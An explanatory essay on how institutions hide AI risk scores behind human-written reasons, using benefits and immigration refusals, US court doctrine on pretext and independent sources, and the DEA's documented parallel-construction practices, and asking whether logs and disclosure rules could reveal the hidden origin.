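# AI conclusions presented as human reasoning: how the origin is hidden, and whether logs and disclosure rules can reveal it

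## What it is to hide an AI's conclusion behind human reasons

Origin laundering means presenting a conclusion that an AI system produced as if people had reached it on their own. It can happen wherever an institution uses AI to score, rank or recommend but a person signs the decision and gives the reasons, as in benefits offices, immigration services, police forces and banks. Such uses are common. US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 as high-impact, according to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026), an article on AI and agency accountability. The model for the problem is parallel construction, in which American police build a second account of how they found their evidence to hide the original source. *Digital Parallel Construction*, Resch's column for defence lawyers, describes AI tools becoming the hidden source.

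### An invented refusal

A woman asks a benefits office for help with her rent. A machine-learning model compares her application with past fraud cases and gives it a score of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The officer who opens the file sees the score at the top of the screen. Normally the officer would check the tenancy agreement and an identity document and approve the claim in ten minutes. This time she spends an hour and a half reading eleven months of bank statements and comparing the form with the tenancy agreement line by line. The claimant gave 3 March as her moving date, but the agreement starts on 20 February. Two cash deposits, of £140 and £200, have no explanation. The officer refuses the claim in a letter that cites inconsistent dates and undeclared income but doesn't mention the score.

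The claimant appeals. She says her landlord handed over the keys late and the deposits were loans from her sister. The tribunal checks the form, the agreement and the statements. The dates differ, the deposits are there, and she has no documents to prove the loans, so the tribunal upholds the refusal. Every sentence in the letter is accurate. But the tribunal never learns that a neighbour whose file had similar problems, and who had a score of 0.12, got her money in ten minutes.

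The discrepancies are weak confirmation of the score, though the officer may well feel that they proved it right. Suppose a ninety-minute search turns up some discrepancy in 60 of every 100 fraudulent files and in 40 of every 100 honest ones. By Bayes' rule, finding one multiplies the odds of fraud by 60/40. An officer who starts from a 30 per cent suspicion (odds of 3 to 7) ends at odds of 9 to 14, or about 39 per cent. If honest and fraudulent files are equally likely to contain discrepancies, finding one does not change the probability of fraud, yet the search still yields grounds for refusal in a large share of cases. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026), a campaign report against risk profiling, applies the point to whole groups, arguing that the more closely an agency examines a group, the more violations it will find there, and that those findings may then be used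 to train the next model.

The officer's behaviour is based on fieldwork. For *Des chiffres et des droits*, Dubois, Paris and Weill (2018) interviewed 22 staff at two French family-benefit offices and observed home visits. Inspectors there tended to presume fraud when a file was selected and to steer their inquiry accordingly. Yet a score of 0.3, meaning a 30 per cent chance of an overpayment, could put a household on their priority list. The share of home inspections that found an overpayment rose from 17 per cent in 2009 to 44 per cent in 2015, and the French agency credited its scores. Better selection would produce such a rise, but so would longer and more suspicious inspections, and Dubois and colleagues report that inspections did become longer and more thorough.

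### Three conditions

The invented refusal counts as origin laundering because it meets three conditions together:

1. The AI output made a real difference to the conclusion. Without the 0.87, the officer would have approved the claim.
2. The stated reasons appear independent of the AI output. Anyone reading the letter would suppose that the officer came across the dates and the deposits in the ordinary course of checking.
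3. The AI step is missing from what a reviewer sees. The score appears neither in the letter nor in the appeal file.

An AI output made "a real difference" if the conclusion would not have followed without it. The output need not be the only cause or a direct one. In the example, it affected the conclusion by changing how long the officer looked. A "reviewer" is anyone whose job or right it is to test the decision, including the claimant. A statement on the agency's website that it may use AI does not make up for the omission, because the tribunal learns nothing from it about this file.

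The definition does not require the stated reasons to be false, and it does not require anyone to intend a deception.

### Variations on the example

It would be open reliance on AI if the letter instead began with the model's high-risk rating of the application, then gave the findings of the officer who examined it after that rating. The claimant might still lose, and the model might still be a bad one, but she would know there was a model she could challenge.

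Suppose the office again leaves out the score, but the evidence is different. It checks every applicant's tenancy against the land registry, whatever the score, and finds that the supposed landlord does not own the flat. It would have refused the application whether the score was 0.12 or 0.87. This is independent corroboration, meaning evidence that the office would have found without the AI output and that would have carried the same weight without it. Resch gives defence lawyers two questions for identifying such evidence: whether the corroboration was independent or only confirmed what the algorithm had already suggested, and whether the clean investigative steps took place only because of the algorithm's result.

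A British system shows that officials can judge a case partly independently of the model that flagged it. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to pick out suspicious requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the official record of the system, the department mixes the high-risk requests with a random control group and sends both to staff without risk ratings, so the officer weighs the evidence without knowing the score. The department reports that the model is about three times as effective at finding fraud risk as the control group. Because staff judge both groups blind, a presumption against high scorers cannot explain the gap, so the model evidently provides some information. But blinding only keeps the score from influencing how the officer weighs the evidence. The officer still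 sees a high-risk request because the model selected it, and other requests go through automatically.

Approval without scrutiny is a different failure. The screen shows "refuse", and the officer clicks "confirm" after twenty seconds. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) lists the usual causes: officials lack the time, context or skill to judge the case, they tend to believe computers (automation bias), or they want to reduce their own responsibility by following the system's advice. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object to the phrase "human in the loop" because it makes such systems sound safer than is justified. An agency can look for this failure by measuring how fast officers approve and how often they overrule the system, as Caputo proposes. Those measurements would not flag the officer in the original example, who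 worked for ninety minutes and exercised considerable judgement, but only after she had learned from the score what to look for. Both failures can occur together if the agency sends out the twenty-second refusal as the officer's own assessment.

In another version, the officer never sees a score. She decides to refuse after her ordinary checks, then asks a chatbot to make the letter clearer and kinder. The AI did not affect her conclusion, so nothing about the conclusion's origin is hidden. This may be hard to prove afterwards. Resch cites the prosecutor's office of King County, Washington, which told police in September 2024 that it would not accept report narratives written with AI assistance. One of its objections was that Draft One, a product that drafts police reports from body-camera audio, kept no copy of its draft, so nobody could later separate the police officer's words from the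 software's.

The benefits officer gives human reasons to hide a machine's choice. The reverse, using a machine to hide a human choice, has also been studied. Suppose a manager wants to pay less rent support in one district, sets the model's threshold so low that it flags nearly everyone there, and tells those who complain that the model is neutral. *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2019) calls this agency laundering. The paper's own example is a university department chair who wants to abolish a subject, gives the question to a committee she knows will abolish it, and then says that the committee decided. By the paper's definition, a person launders her agency when she is morally responsible for some domain, gives another person or process a causal role in it, ascribes qualities such as neutrality or reliability to that person or process, thereby obscures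 how far she caused the result, and so fails to account for it properly. A judge rejected a similar excuse in a 2026 case over cancelled humanities grants, writing that the government could not escape liability by "scapegoating ChatGPT", the Miami Herald reported.

### Who supplied what, and who knew

The benefits model supplied a conclusion, or at least a strong suspicion, and the officer supplied the reasons. A language model can instead supply reasons for a conclusion the officer has already reached, if she pastes in the file and asks for the best grounds for refusal. Strictly, this falls outside the three conditions unless those grounds were what persuaded her, but it produces the same sort of letter. A system can also supply both, returning "refuse" with a fluent paragraph of justification. Caputo warns that such a paragraph may cite factors that did not determine the output, and adds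 that explanations written by people have the same weakness.

Canadian immigration offices have for some years used Chinook, a tool for handling large numbers of visa applications. It includes a module of ready-made refusal reasons that officers can adapt to the applicant, according to Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Chinook is an imperfect example of an AI's conclusion hidden behind human reasons, because the immigration department describes it as an Excel-based tool that contains no AI and recommends no decisions, as Karas and Asadi (2026) point out in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*.

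An investigator later needs to know whether the model supplied the conclusion or only the reasons for it. The model's accuracy at detecting fraud matters only if it supplied the conclusion. If it supplied only the reasons, the investigator needs to find out what the officer believed before she typed her request.

The officer in the example knew about the score and left it out. Suppose instead that the file reaches her marked "enhanced check", with no score and no mention of a model. She finds the same discrepancies and writes the same letter in good faith. The refusal still meets all three conditions, although she has concealed nothing, and only the institution knows where the case came from. The British system is designed to work this way. The officer does not learn that the model generated the referral, and the department counts this among its safeguards against human bias. This makes sense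 as a way to protect the officer's judgement, but it also means that she cannot disclose the model's part in her reasons even if she wants to.

Officials can also be only partly informed. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) describes civil servants in the Netherlands who had to manually review people a system had marked as fraud risks, but who got no information about why the scores were high. Such an official could truthfully report that there was a score but couldn't explain it.

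Blame depends heavily on what the officer knew. An officer who hides a score from a tribunal is more to blame than one who didn't know about it, but the claimant receives the same letter in both cases.

### What an audit and a contestation need to know

The provenance of a conclusion is the history of which people, data and systems contributed to it, and in what order. In the invented case, past fraud cases went into the model, the model produced the number, the number led to the ninety-minute search, and the search produced the two grounds. The letter shows only the last of these steps, but two kinds of checking depend on the earlier ones.

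An audit examines how a system behaves across many decisions. It needs the scores of people the model flagged and people it did not, the outcome of each case, and some record of what officers saw. For example, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the department's fairness assessment for 2024–25, found that the model was more likely to refer non-UK nationals than UK nationals, yet officers rejected the referred requests of both groups at equivalent rates. Some age groups were more likely to be referred, but their referrals were less likely to be correct. The department judged concerns of discrimination to be minimal and committed to retraining the model. Age was the only legally protected characteristic it could test, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered its equality questions. Refusal letters would not have revealed these patterns, because people the model did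 not flag receive no refusal.

Contestation is an affected person's challenge to a decision, including to the method that produced it. It requires less data than an audit, but the data must concern that person's own case and arrive before the deadline to appeal. Lighthouse Reports' *France's Digital Inquisition* describes a French mother, whom it calls Juliette, who learned from an investigator that she owed thousands of euros. She did not know at the time that an algorithm was flagging people like her. Claimants in France can obtain their score only through a formal request under data-protection law, so they must first suspect that a score exists. In Britain, a claimant can appeal against a refused advance in the ordinary way, with "no distinct process for the model", according to the DWP record.

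The woman in the invented case knows enough from her letter to ask whether the dates differ and whether the deposits were income. She cannot ask other questions, because they depend on things she has not seen.

| Question | What she would need to have seen |
|---|---|
| Why did the officer read eleven months of my bank statements? | That a score existed |
| Was the score wrong about me? | The score and the facts it rested on |
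| Do people with the same discrepancies and low scores get paid? | Outcomes for comparable files |
| Does the model flag people like me too often? | Referral and outcome rates by group |
| Would the officer have refused me anyway? | A record, made at the time, of what she saw and when |

Suspecting the answer may not help her much. In *Haghshenas v. The Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2023), an Iranian entrepreneur whom Canada had refused a work permit argued before the Federal Court that the decision relied on AI, namely the Chinook software. The judge accepted that software had assembled some of the input, but held that the refusal's validity depended on its reasonableness, "whether or not artificial intelligence was used". A year later, in *Mehrara*, applicants asked for the officer's working notes, the tool's risk indicators and the underlying spreadsheet. According to Administrative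 Law Matters, the court did not require their disclosure and called an officer's thoughts "only marginally relevant" to assessing the reasons. The applicants still won, because the officer's reasons had not dealt with their detailed evidence. She could not win this way, because it works only against badly reasoned refusal letters and the benefits officer's letter was not badly reasoned.

As Karas and Asadi read the Canadian cases, a challenger must connect the tool to a concrete error in the decision. But the court declined to order production of the material that would make that connection. The judge in *Mehrara* did caution the government that systematically deleting what such tools generate may not be best practice.

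## Whether origin matters when the stated reasons are good

The Canadian judges examined the officers' reasons and took little interest in the software behind them. A serious philosophical argument supports this approach. Whether good grounds support a conclusion is separate from how someone reached it. People also misreport their own reasoning, so officials could not reliably state the true origin of a decision even before they had computers. And a person who receives a decision backed by sound reasons has received what she was due, so nobody has wronged her.

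### The case for ignoring origin

The distinction between finding a claim and justifying it comes from the philosophy of science. In *Experience and Prediction*, Reichenbach (1938) contrasted the way a thinker finds a theorem with the way he presents it to the public. He called the first the "context of discovery", which is a subject for psychologists, and the second the "context of justification", which is a matter of logic. Real thinking is vague and skips steps, so Reichenbach wanted philosophers to replace it with a "rational reconstruction", a series of steps that properly connects the starting point to the result. He did not consider it an objection that nobody had actually thought in those steps. Laudan, a later philosopher of science, explains that the two contexts are two kinds of account, not stages in time. A historian's account of a discovery can include everything that happened,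 while the reconstruction includes only what bears on whether the hypothesis is true.

On this view, the score of 0.87 in the invented refusal is relevant to a history of the case, but the tribunal needs only the dates and the deposits.

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) emphasizes that people's accounts of their own reasoning are unreliable. A lender may warm to a well-dressed applicant within seconds, and a judge who has settled on a fair outcome may search the precedents until something supports it. Research the paper cites suggests that prejudicial publicity affects judges much as it affects jurors, and appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's assessment of a witness. Yet in 2018 a committee of the British House of Lords called it unacceptable to deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless the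 system could fully explain its decisions. Zerilli and colleagues see this as a double standard. If Mary stays home on a Saturday night, her friends accept saving for a house as the explanation without asking about her neurons. The paper recommends explaining AI systems at the same everyday level, for example by telling a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest insurance if she had driven less at night.

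In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue that people subject to automated decisions need a right to a justification rather than a right to an explanation. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In their example, John gives blood because he wants the blood service to test him for a disease. That explains what he did but doesn't justify it, since he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting anyone at risk. They point out that appeal judges assess normative reasons, checking whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound even if they suspect that the judge, a former prosecutor, simply favours the police.

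Babic and colleagues also doubt that the usual explanations of complex models are real explanations. LIME, a popular tool, explains why a model refused someone a loan by building a much simpler linear model that gives the same answer for that applicant. The linear model approximates the complex one only for cases close to that applicant's, so the next applicant needs a linear model with different weights. They call the result a rationalisation. A justification is also usually composed after the conclusion is fixed, but they accept this because a justification isn't meant to describe what caused the decision.

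An undisclosed model can influence a decision without wronging anyone. Suppose a model's score prompts a benefits officer to search the land registry, and the officer finds that the claimant owns the flat she says she rents. The rules bar owners from rent support, so any competent official who knew this would have refused the claim. Learning about the model would give the claimant no ground of appeal, and she has lost only the chance of receiving money she was not entitled to.

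### Reasons found by looking for them

The land registry entry settles the claim by itself. Most evidence doesn't, and its weight depends on how somebody collected it.

In a made-up example, a fraudulent file fails any given check 10 per cent of the time, an honest file fails 5 per cent of the time, and the checks are independent. If an officer runs five checks and the file fails one, that result is about 1.6 times as likely from a fraudulent file as from an honest one. If she runs twenty checks and the file fails one, the result is only about 0.7 times as likely from a fraudulent file, so it is slight evidence of honesty, because the nineteen passes outweigh the failure. Someone reading a refusal letter that mentions only the one discrepancy can't tell how many checks she ran.

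The distinction between discovery and justification does not make the search irrelevant, because on Laudan's reading a reconstruction must keep whatever bears on the truth of the hypothesis, including the number of checks. Reichenbach himself required a reconstruction to match the actual thinking closely enough that the thinker would accept it as what she meant. An officer who had been relying on a fraud score might not recognise her reasoning in a letter that omitted it. *The Fall of Reichenbach* is more critical, arguing that his rule also prevents theories of knowledge from capturing inquiry.

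Someone who thinks origin doesn't matter could accept the arithmetic and require officers to list the checks a file passed, still without mentioning the model. The list would correct the weight of the evidence in this file, but the claimant still wouldn't know why she got twenty checks and her neighbour got five. A later section describes computer tests of how easily a search can find reasons for any decision.

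### One source counted as two

Hiding the origin of a conclusion can also make one piece of evidence look like two. Suppose a witness to a robbery looks at a set of photographs that includes the suspect's. Using illustrative numbers again, suppose the witness picks the suspect 60 per cent of the time if he is the culprit, and 5 per cent of the time if he is an innocent man whom the police came across at random. A pick is therefore 12 times as likely if the suspect is guilty. Statisticians call this figure the likelihood ratio.

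Now suppose the police found the suspect by running a picture of the robber through a face-recognition system. The system returns people who look like the robber, so an innocent suspect is probably a lookalike, and the witness picks an innocent lookalike 30 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio falls to 2. In both versions, the odds of guilt before the witness looks are 1 to 4, a probability of 20 per cent, and multiplying those odds by the likelihood ratio gives the odds afterwards.

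| | Suspect found without the algorithm | Suspect chosen by the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Witness picks him if guilty | 60% | 60% |
| Witness picks him if innocent | 5% | 30% |
| Likelihood ratio | 12 | 2 |
| Odds of guilt before the pick | 1 to 4 | 1 to 4 |
| Odds of guilt after the pick | 3 to 1 | 1 to 2 |
| Probability of guilt after the pick | 75% | 33% |

The witness is equally honest and confident in both columns. But in one, the algorithm has already used the resemblance she is reacting to, so her choice adds much less to its result than it seems to.

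The search may also change the odds of guilt before the witness looks, although the table holds those odds fixed. A good system searching the right set of photographs could raise them considerably. If it raised them to 3 to 2, or 60 per cent, even the weaker identification would bring the probability of guilt to 75 per cent. A court that knew about the search could therefore end up just as sure, but it would first have to ask how good the search was. If the police leave the search out, as they have in real cases, the court treats the witness as independent corroboration and has no reason to ask.

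### The same mistake in many files

Zerilli and colleagues argue that the standard of transparency should depend on what is at stake, whether a person or a machine decides. They consider whether algorithms should meet a higher standard because a faulty model affects every office that uses it, while an officer with similar faults affects only the files that officer handles. They reject this reason because a national supreme court also affects everybody.

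Zerilli and colleagues are right that machines are not alone in having wide influence, but a supreme court publishes its rulings, so lawyers can see which later judgments rest on a bad one and attack it directly. When offices hide their use of a model, a thousand refusals look like separate human judgements, each with its own inconsistent dates or unexplained deposits. A tribunal that hears them one at a time is unlikely to notice the common cause. Concealment also conflicts with Zerilli and colleagues' own principle that high-stakes decisions need performance audits, with regular monitoring and independent reviews, because nobody can audit a system without knowing that it exists. Babic and colleagues likewise say that people can trust a model they don't understand if it is both reliable and justifiable. Good reasons in a letter can help show that a decision is justifiable, but not that the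 model is reliable.

Babic and colleagues give the example of a hospital that treats the sickest patients first during a flu outbreak, and refuses treatment to Black patients four times as often as to white patients. The policy is still justified if the white patients really are sicker, but it may not be if illness is harder to detect in Black patients. In both cases, the hospital could give each patient it turns away the same respectable reason, that others are sicker. Someone has to look at the overall pattern of refusals, and then at how the hospital measures sickness, to learn which explanation is right.

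Some people affected by an AI-aided decision never receive a reason for it. Karlan, in *Authenticity in algorithm-aided decision-making*, imagines Hallie, a hiring manager with more than 250 applications for one job. A résumé filter picks 15, she interviews six, and she hires someone who does the job well. Her reasons for choosing that person may be excellent, but Karlan thinks it very likely that she has broken her own commitment to a fair search, since such filters can worsen the biases of human recruiters. His main concern is that she has unintentionally acted against her own values. But any applicants treated unfairly would be among the 235 or so whom the filter removed, and checking her reasons for the successful hire would not reveal the unfairness.

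### The chance to challenge the method

Babic and colleagues value justifications partly as a check on power, because a decision-maker who gives one has to say something that others can scrutinise. That check is weaker if she leaves out the model, since others then scrutinise only what she chose to mention. Babic and colleagues accept in a note that a misleading narrative is, to that extent, a worse justification. The benefits officer's letter is misleading because it leaves out the score, though an ordinary after-the-fact justification need not mislead anyone.

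In another note, they concede that evidence of a bribe would matter on appeal, although appeal judges normally ignore a trial judge's motives. The bribe would count even if the judge's opinion were perfectly argued. So even people who put justification first accept that some origins matter, and the dispute is over whether a hidden AI output is one of them. A closer comparison than a bribe is an expert report that a judge reads in private. The expert may be right, but the losing side has had no chance to point out an error. A bribe is a weaker comparison because a fraud score may be accurate and honestly produced. So is a judge's unspoken sympathy for the police, because she may not be aware of it and could not easily document it.

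This comparison also answers much of the complaint about double standards. Zerilli and colleagues object to demands for a machine's inner workings when nobody demands a judge's. Telling a tribunal that the officer saw a score of 0.87 before she opened the bank statements doesn't reveal how the model works. It tells the tribunal what she had in front of her, which it could reasonably also want to know if she had seen a consultant's memo or an anonymous tip. The office can record what was on the screen without asking the officer what influenced her, so experiments on how poorly people know their own reasons don't undermine this disclosure.

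One reply is that challenges exist to correct wrong decisions, so a challenge to the method is pointless when the decision is right. This works if the tribunal already knows the decision is right, but usually the tribunal has to judge that from the file, which the office has edited.

### Pretext and independent sources in policing

American courts dealt with decisions whose origins were hidden long before officials used AI, and they treat them differently in policing and administrative law. The leading case on pretext, where police use a lawful ground as cover for another purpose, is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Whren v. United States* (1996). Plainclothes vice officers in Washington became suspicious of a truck that waited more than 20 seconds at a stop sign, turned without signalling and sped off. They caught up with it, supposedly to warn the driver about traffic violations, and saw crack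 cocaine in the passenger's hands.

The defendants argued that traffic rules are so detailed that police can catch almost any driver breaking one. They asked the Court to consider whether a reasonable officer would have stopped the truck for the traffic violation alone. Such an officer probably would not have, because local police rules let plainclothes officers in unmarked cars enforce traffic law only against violations that posed an immediate threat to safety. The justices unanimously rejected the test. The officers had probable cause, meaning adequate grounds to believe the driver had broken the law, and in such cases an officer's intentions "play no role" under the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches and seizures. The Court added that under the proposed test, judges would have to guess how an imaginary officer would have reacted, and people's rights would vary with local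 police practice. Drivers who believe police selected them by race must rely on the Equal Protection Clause, which guarantees equal treatment. Carbado and Feingold (2022), who criticize the decision, wrote an alternative opinion in Justice Marshall's name that forbids both racially selective and pretextual stops.

Applied to AI, *Whren* would protect a stop that an algorithm suggested, so long as the driver really had broken a traffic rule.

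In *Murray v. United States* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how police had obtained their evidence. Federal agents forced their way into a Boston warehouse without a warrant, saw bales later found to be marijuana, and left. They applied for a warrant without mentioning that they had been inside, returned with it about eight hours after the break-in, and seized 270 bales. The Court held that prosecutors could use the bales if the later search was a "genuinely independent source". It would not be independent if what the agents saw inside had prompted them to seek the warrant, or if they had told the magistrate what they saw and this had affected his decision to issue it. The trial court had never found that the agents would have sought a warrant without the first entry, so the justices sent the case back to decide that question.

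Justice Marshall, dissenting with two colleagues, thought the test too easy to pass. Agents can leave the first entry out of the application and later testify that they had always planned to get a warrant. He warned that the independence might be "illusory" when the same team ran both searches. He wanted courts to require historical facts that others could verify. This case had none, because nobody had begun preparing an application before the break-in. His clearest example of real independence was a separate line of investigation, shielded from the unlawful search, that turned up the same evidence. The majority answered that trial judges need not believe officers whose assurances are implausible.

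The *Murray* test works well for hidden AI outputs. The benefits officer's ninety-minute search would fail it because the score prompted the search. A land registry check that the office had already ordered for every applicant would pass, and a date on the order would easily meet Marshall's demand for verifiable facts. But the doctrine applies only when the first source was unlawful. Consulting a fraud model is usually lawful, so a defendant or claimant can use the reasoning in *Murray* but can't get its remedy, the exclusion of evidence.

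### After-the-fact and contrived reasons in administrative law

Courts reviewing U.S. federal agencies start from a different rule, which comes from the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). They must assess an agency's order on the grounds "upon which the record discloses that its action was based". In that case, the managers of a utility holding company had bought its preferred shares while the Commission was considering plans to reorganise the company. The Commission refused to let them convert those shares into new stock on the same terms as other shareholders, saying that it was applying principles courts had already established. The Supreme Court found that courts had established no such principles. The Commission also defended its order by citing its long experience of how managers can exploit a reorganisation. The Court would not uphold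 the order on that ground, even though it might have been a good reason, because the Commission had not relied on it when making the order.

When the case came back in 1947, the U.S. Supreme Court added that an agency must state its basis clearly enough for judges to understand it without guessing. Courts are less strict with Congress and with lower courts. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, an article in the *Yale Law Journal*, notes that courts regularly uphold legislation on grounds that Congress never stated, and that appeal courts can affirm a lower court that reached the right result for the wrong reasons.

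*Chenery* stops an agency's lawyers from inventing better reasons once the agency is in court. It is less useful against origin laundering. The benefits officer wrote her reasons after the model produced its score but before she signed the refusal, so legally they are the reasons given at the time of the decision. A court would look for anything earlier in the administrative record, the documents an agency must hand over to show what it considered, but the office has left the score out.

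The U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) comes closer to the problem. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had decided to put a citizenship question on the 2020 census, and said that the Department of Justice needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. According to Justia's summary of the case (2019), the evidence showed that Ross had begun working to reinstate the question a week into his tenure, with no concern for voting rights, and that his staff had tried to get other agencies to request the data before settling on the voting-rights rationale. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2019) describes the stated reason as reasonable and reasonably explained, but contrived. The Court sent the decision back because the reason was contrived. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that agencies must offer "genuine justifications" and that accepting contrived ones would make judicial review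 "an empty ritual", in a passage quoted by the public broadcaster NWPB (2019). Courthouse News reported that three justices disagreed, in an opinion by Justice Thomas.

Here a majority of the Court rejected the idea that a good reason is enough regardless of what led to it. But the ruling would not clearly help the benefits claimant, because Roberts limited it to "unusual circumstances", and the challengers had evidence of what Ross wanted before he had his reason. The benefits officer may sincerely believe that the discrepancies justify refusal, especially if nobody told her about the score, and if she does, her reason is not contrived.

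The two fields differ because their officials' power to act rests on different things. A police officer may lawfully stop a car if certain facts exist, whatever the officer hopes to find. *Whren* itself recognizes an exception for searches that the law allows without probable cause because they serve a particular purpose, such as listing the contents of an impounded car or inspecting a regulated business. Purpose matters in these searches, so officers may not use them as a ruse to look for evidence of crime.

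Agencies usually have discretion, which means that several decisions would be lawful and Congress has left the choice among them to the agency. A judge who upheld the choice for a reason the agency never held would be making the choice herself. She therefore needs the agency's actual reason, because the law authorised the agency to make the judgement. On this reasoning, an AI output matters most when an official has used it in place of judgement she was supposed to exercise herself.

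### Which decisions fit which argument

People who think origin is irrelevant have the better argument when a reviewer can check the stated reason completely, the reason is enough to settle the matter, and the rule leaves no discretion. The clearest example is a mathematical proof, but a land registry entry and an application that arrived after a fixed deadline also qualify. The case for ignoring the AI is stronger if the official would have found the decisive fact without it, because every other applicant would have faced the same check.

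Those who think origin matters have the better argument when the reasons are pieces of evidence that someone must weigh, or when the official had a real choice. Examples include witness identifications, findings that a claimant is not credible, suspicions of fraud, parole decisions and job shortlists. In these cases, a reviewer who doesn't know about the AI output can give the evidence the wrong weight or mistake the system's judgement for the official's.

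In many decisions, the stated reason is true, but officials found it only because an algorithm chose whom to examine. A driver did fail to signal, or a claimant did own a flat, but officials didn't examine other people who had done the same. The stated reason may be enough to defeat the individual's appeal, but only an audit could show whether the algorithm chose people fairly.

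## The record of parallel construction in American policing

American police have long used genuine traffic violations to hide why they stopped a car. Such stops are one of the best-documented forms of parallel construction, the practice of hiding a source by giving a different account of how the evidence was found. The hidden source has usually been a wiretap, an informant or a database of phone records, and later cases include face-recognition searches. Training notes, court transcripts and an official inquiry show how the practice works and how hard it has been for outsiders to uncover.

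### From the tip to the traffic stop

The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) created its Special Operations Division in 1994 to fight Latin American cartels. The division works with about two dozen agencies, including the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. It sends tips to investigators around the country. Reuters' *US directs agents to cover up program used to investigate Americans* (Shiffman and Cooke, 2013) describes what investigators do with the tips.

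A former federal agent said that the Special Operations Division (SOD) would give agents only a truck stop, a time and a vehicle to watch for. The agents then asked the state police to find an excuse to stop the vehicle and have a drug dog search it. After an arrest, they pretended that the investigation had begun with the traffic stop. Under written instructions, agents were to leave the division out of reports, affidavits, testimony and conversations with prosecutors, and use "normal investigative techniques to recreate the information provided by SOD".

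Human Rights Watch's *Dark Side*, published in January 2018, draws on court decisions to describe what police call "whisper stops" or "wall stops". A federal official gives a local officer a description of a vehicle, sometimes with no explanation. The officer waits for a traffic violation, such as speeding, drifting over a lane line or having windows tinted too dark, before stopping the car. Nathaniel Burney, a former New York narcotics prosecutor, wrote on his blog that it is practically impossible to drive very far without committing some violation.

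A violation such as illegally tinted windows makes the stop lawful under *Whren*, whatever the officer's motive. The officer asks to search the car and, if the driver refuses, can bring a dog to sniff it, which doesn't legally count as a search. An officer who still has no grounds for a search may tell the driver he is free to go and then start a "consensual conversation", hoping for an answer that provides them. If drugs turn up, the officer can start the arrest report with the tinted windows.

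In a Georgia case, a defence lawyer got a state trooper to agree that he had been pretending in order to protect an informant. The judge told the lawyer that the pretence made no difference under Supreme Court law, "so move on". The federal appeals court for the western states also upheld a stop in which officers told the driver they had seen a violation that never happened. Judge Marsha Berzon agreed that precedent required this result but wrote that such precedents "enable artifice and abuse". In 2007, the same court approved a ruse in which the government staged a traffic accident, a theft of the defendant's car and a high-speed chase to conceal DEA surveillance.

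The local officer who writes the report may know as little about the source of a tip as the benefits officer whose file arrives marked "enhanced check", even though the people who sent the tip know what they are hiding. Arthur Rizer, a former prosecutor who worked at the division from 2010 to 2013, told Human Rights Watch that the aim was to let police open an investigation without being able to work out where the information came from.

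Investigators who find a phone number through a secret database can also subpoena the same call records openly and cite the response to the subpoena. In an Albuquerque case, defence lawyers used video from a bus station to allege that a DEA agent had secretly searched luggage during a layover, then waited for the passengers to reboard and asked the defendant for permission to search his bag.

### How outsiders learned of it

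The idea of parallel construction is decades older than the public debate about it. In a declassified 1983 document found by Human Rights Watch, officials proposed helping drug agencies develop evidence independently to "build a firebreak in the evidentiary [trail]" leading back to intelligence sources. The earliest published court opinions the group found on stops that may have used this method concern Indiana and Illinois in 1985.

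Shiffman and Cooke relied on undated internal documents, a dozen current or former agents who confirmed they had used the technique, and two senior DEA officials who defended it anonymously. In *DEA policies on "parallel construction"*, the journalist CJ Ciaramella cited their story when he asked the agency for its training material under the Freedom of Information Act. According to the notes he obtained, the military and intelligence services never have to prove anything to the public, whereas drug agents must both convince a jury and protect sources. The same release includes a 2007 presentation, which states that parallel construction "can shield information that might otherwise be discoverable", meaning information the defence could otherwise demand.

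An entry in the US tax agency's manual told agents to omit the division's tips from affidavits, court proceedings and investigative files, according to a Reuters report quoted by the digital-rights group EFF (2013). The agency posted the entry online in 2005 and 2006 and removed it in early 2007, six years before Reuters reported it.

Human Rights Watch examined records from 95 federal and state criminal cases and conducted 24 interviews with defence lawyers, officials and outside experts. All the cases were relevant to parallel construction, but not all were proven instances of it. In some, the government admitted a whisper stop, while in others defence lawyers suspected a hidden source and never got an answer. The researchers also sent records requests to 22 federal agencies, many of which had not given a final response when the report was finished.

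Only the Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, had a legal right to see the files of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). For *A Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Use of Administrative Subpoenas* (2019), its investigators read more than 175,000 pages and held over 50 interviews. The DEA still withheld or delayed material without sufficient reason, and the investigators learned of many highly relevant documents only when witnesses mentioned them. The DEA's cooperation improved markedly from mid-2015.

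### Phone records and Hemisphere

The Inspector General examined three programmes that depended on administrative subpoenas, which the DEA can issue without a judge's approval. In the first, from the early 1990s until 2013, the agency collected records of calls from the United States to countries it linked to drugs. The records included the numbers, times and lengths of the calls, but not their content. In the second, from 2008 to 2013, it collected the names of everyone who bought a certain product from selected sellers. The product is blacked out in the public version of the review, but Gizmodo reported that a missed redaction pointed to money counters.

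The third programme, Hemisphere, began in 2007. A phone company keeps billions of call records going back more than 15 years. Press reports identify the company as AT&T, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. When an investigator sends a subpoena about one number, the company searches its records and reports within hours or days which numbers were in contact with it. According to a letter from the US senator Ron Wyden (2023), the company can also extend the analysis to "two levels" of records for one target, meaning the phone records of everyone who communicated with that person.

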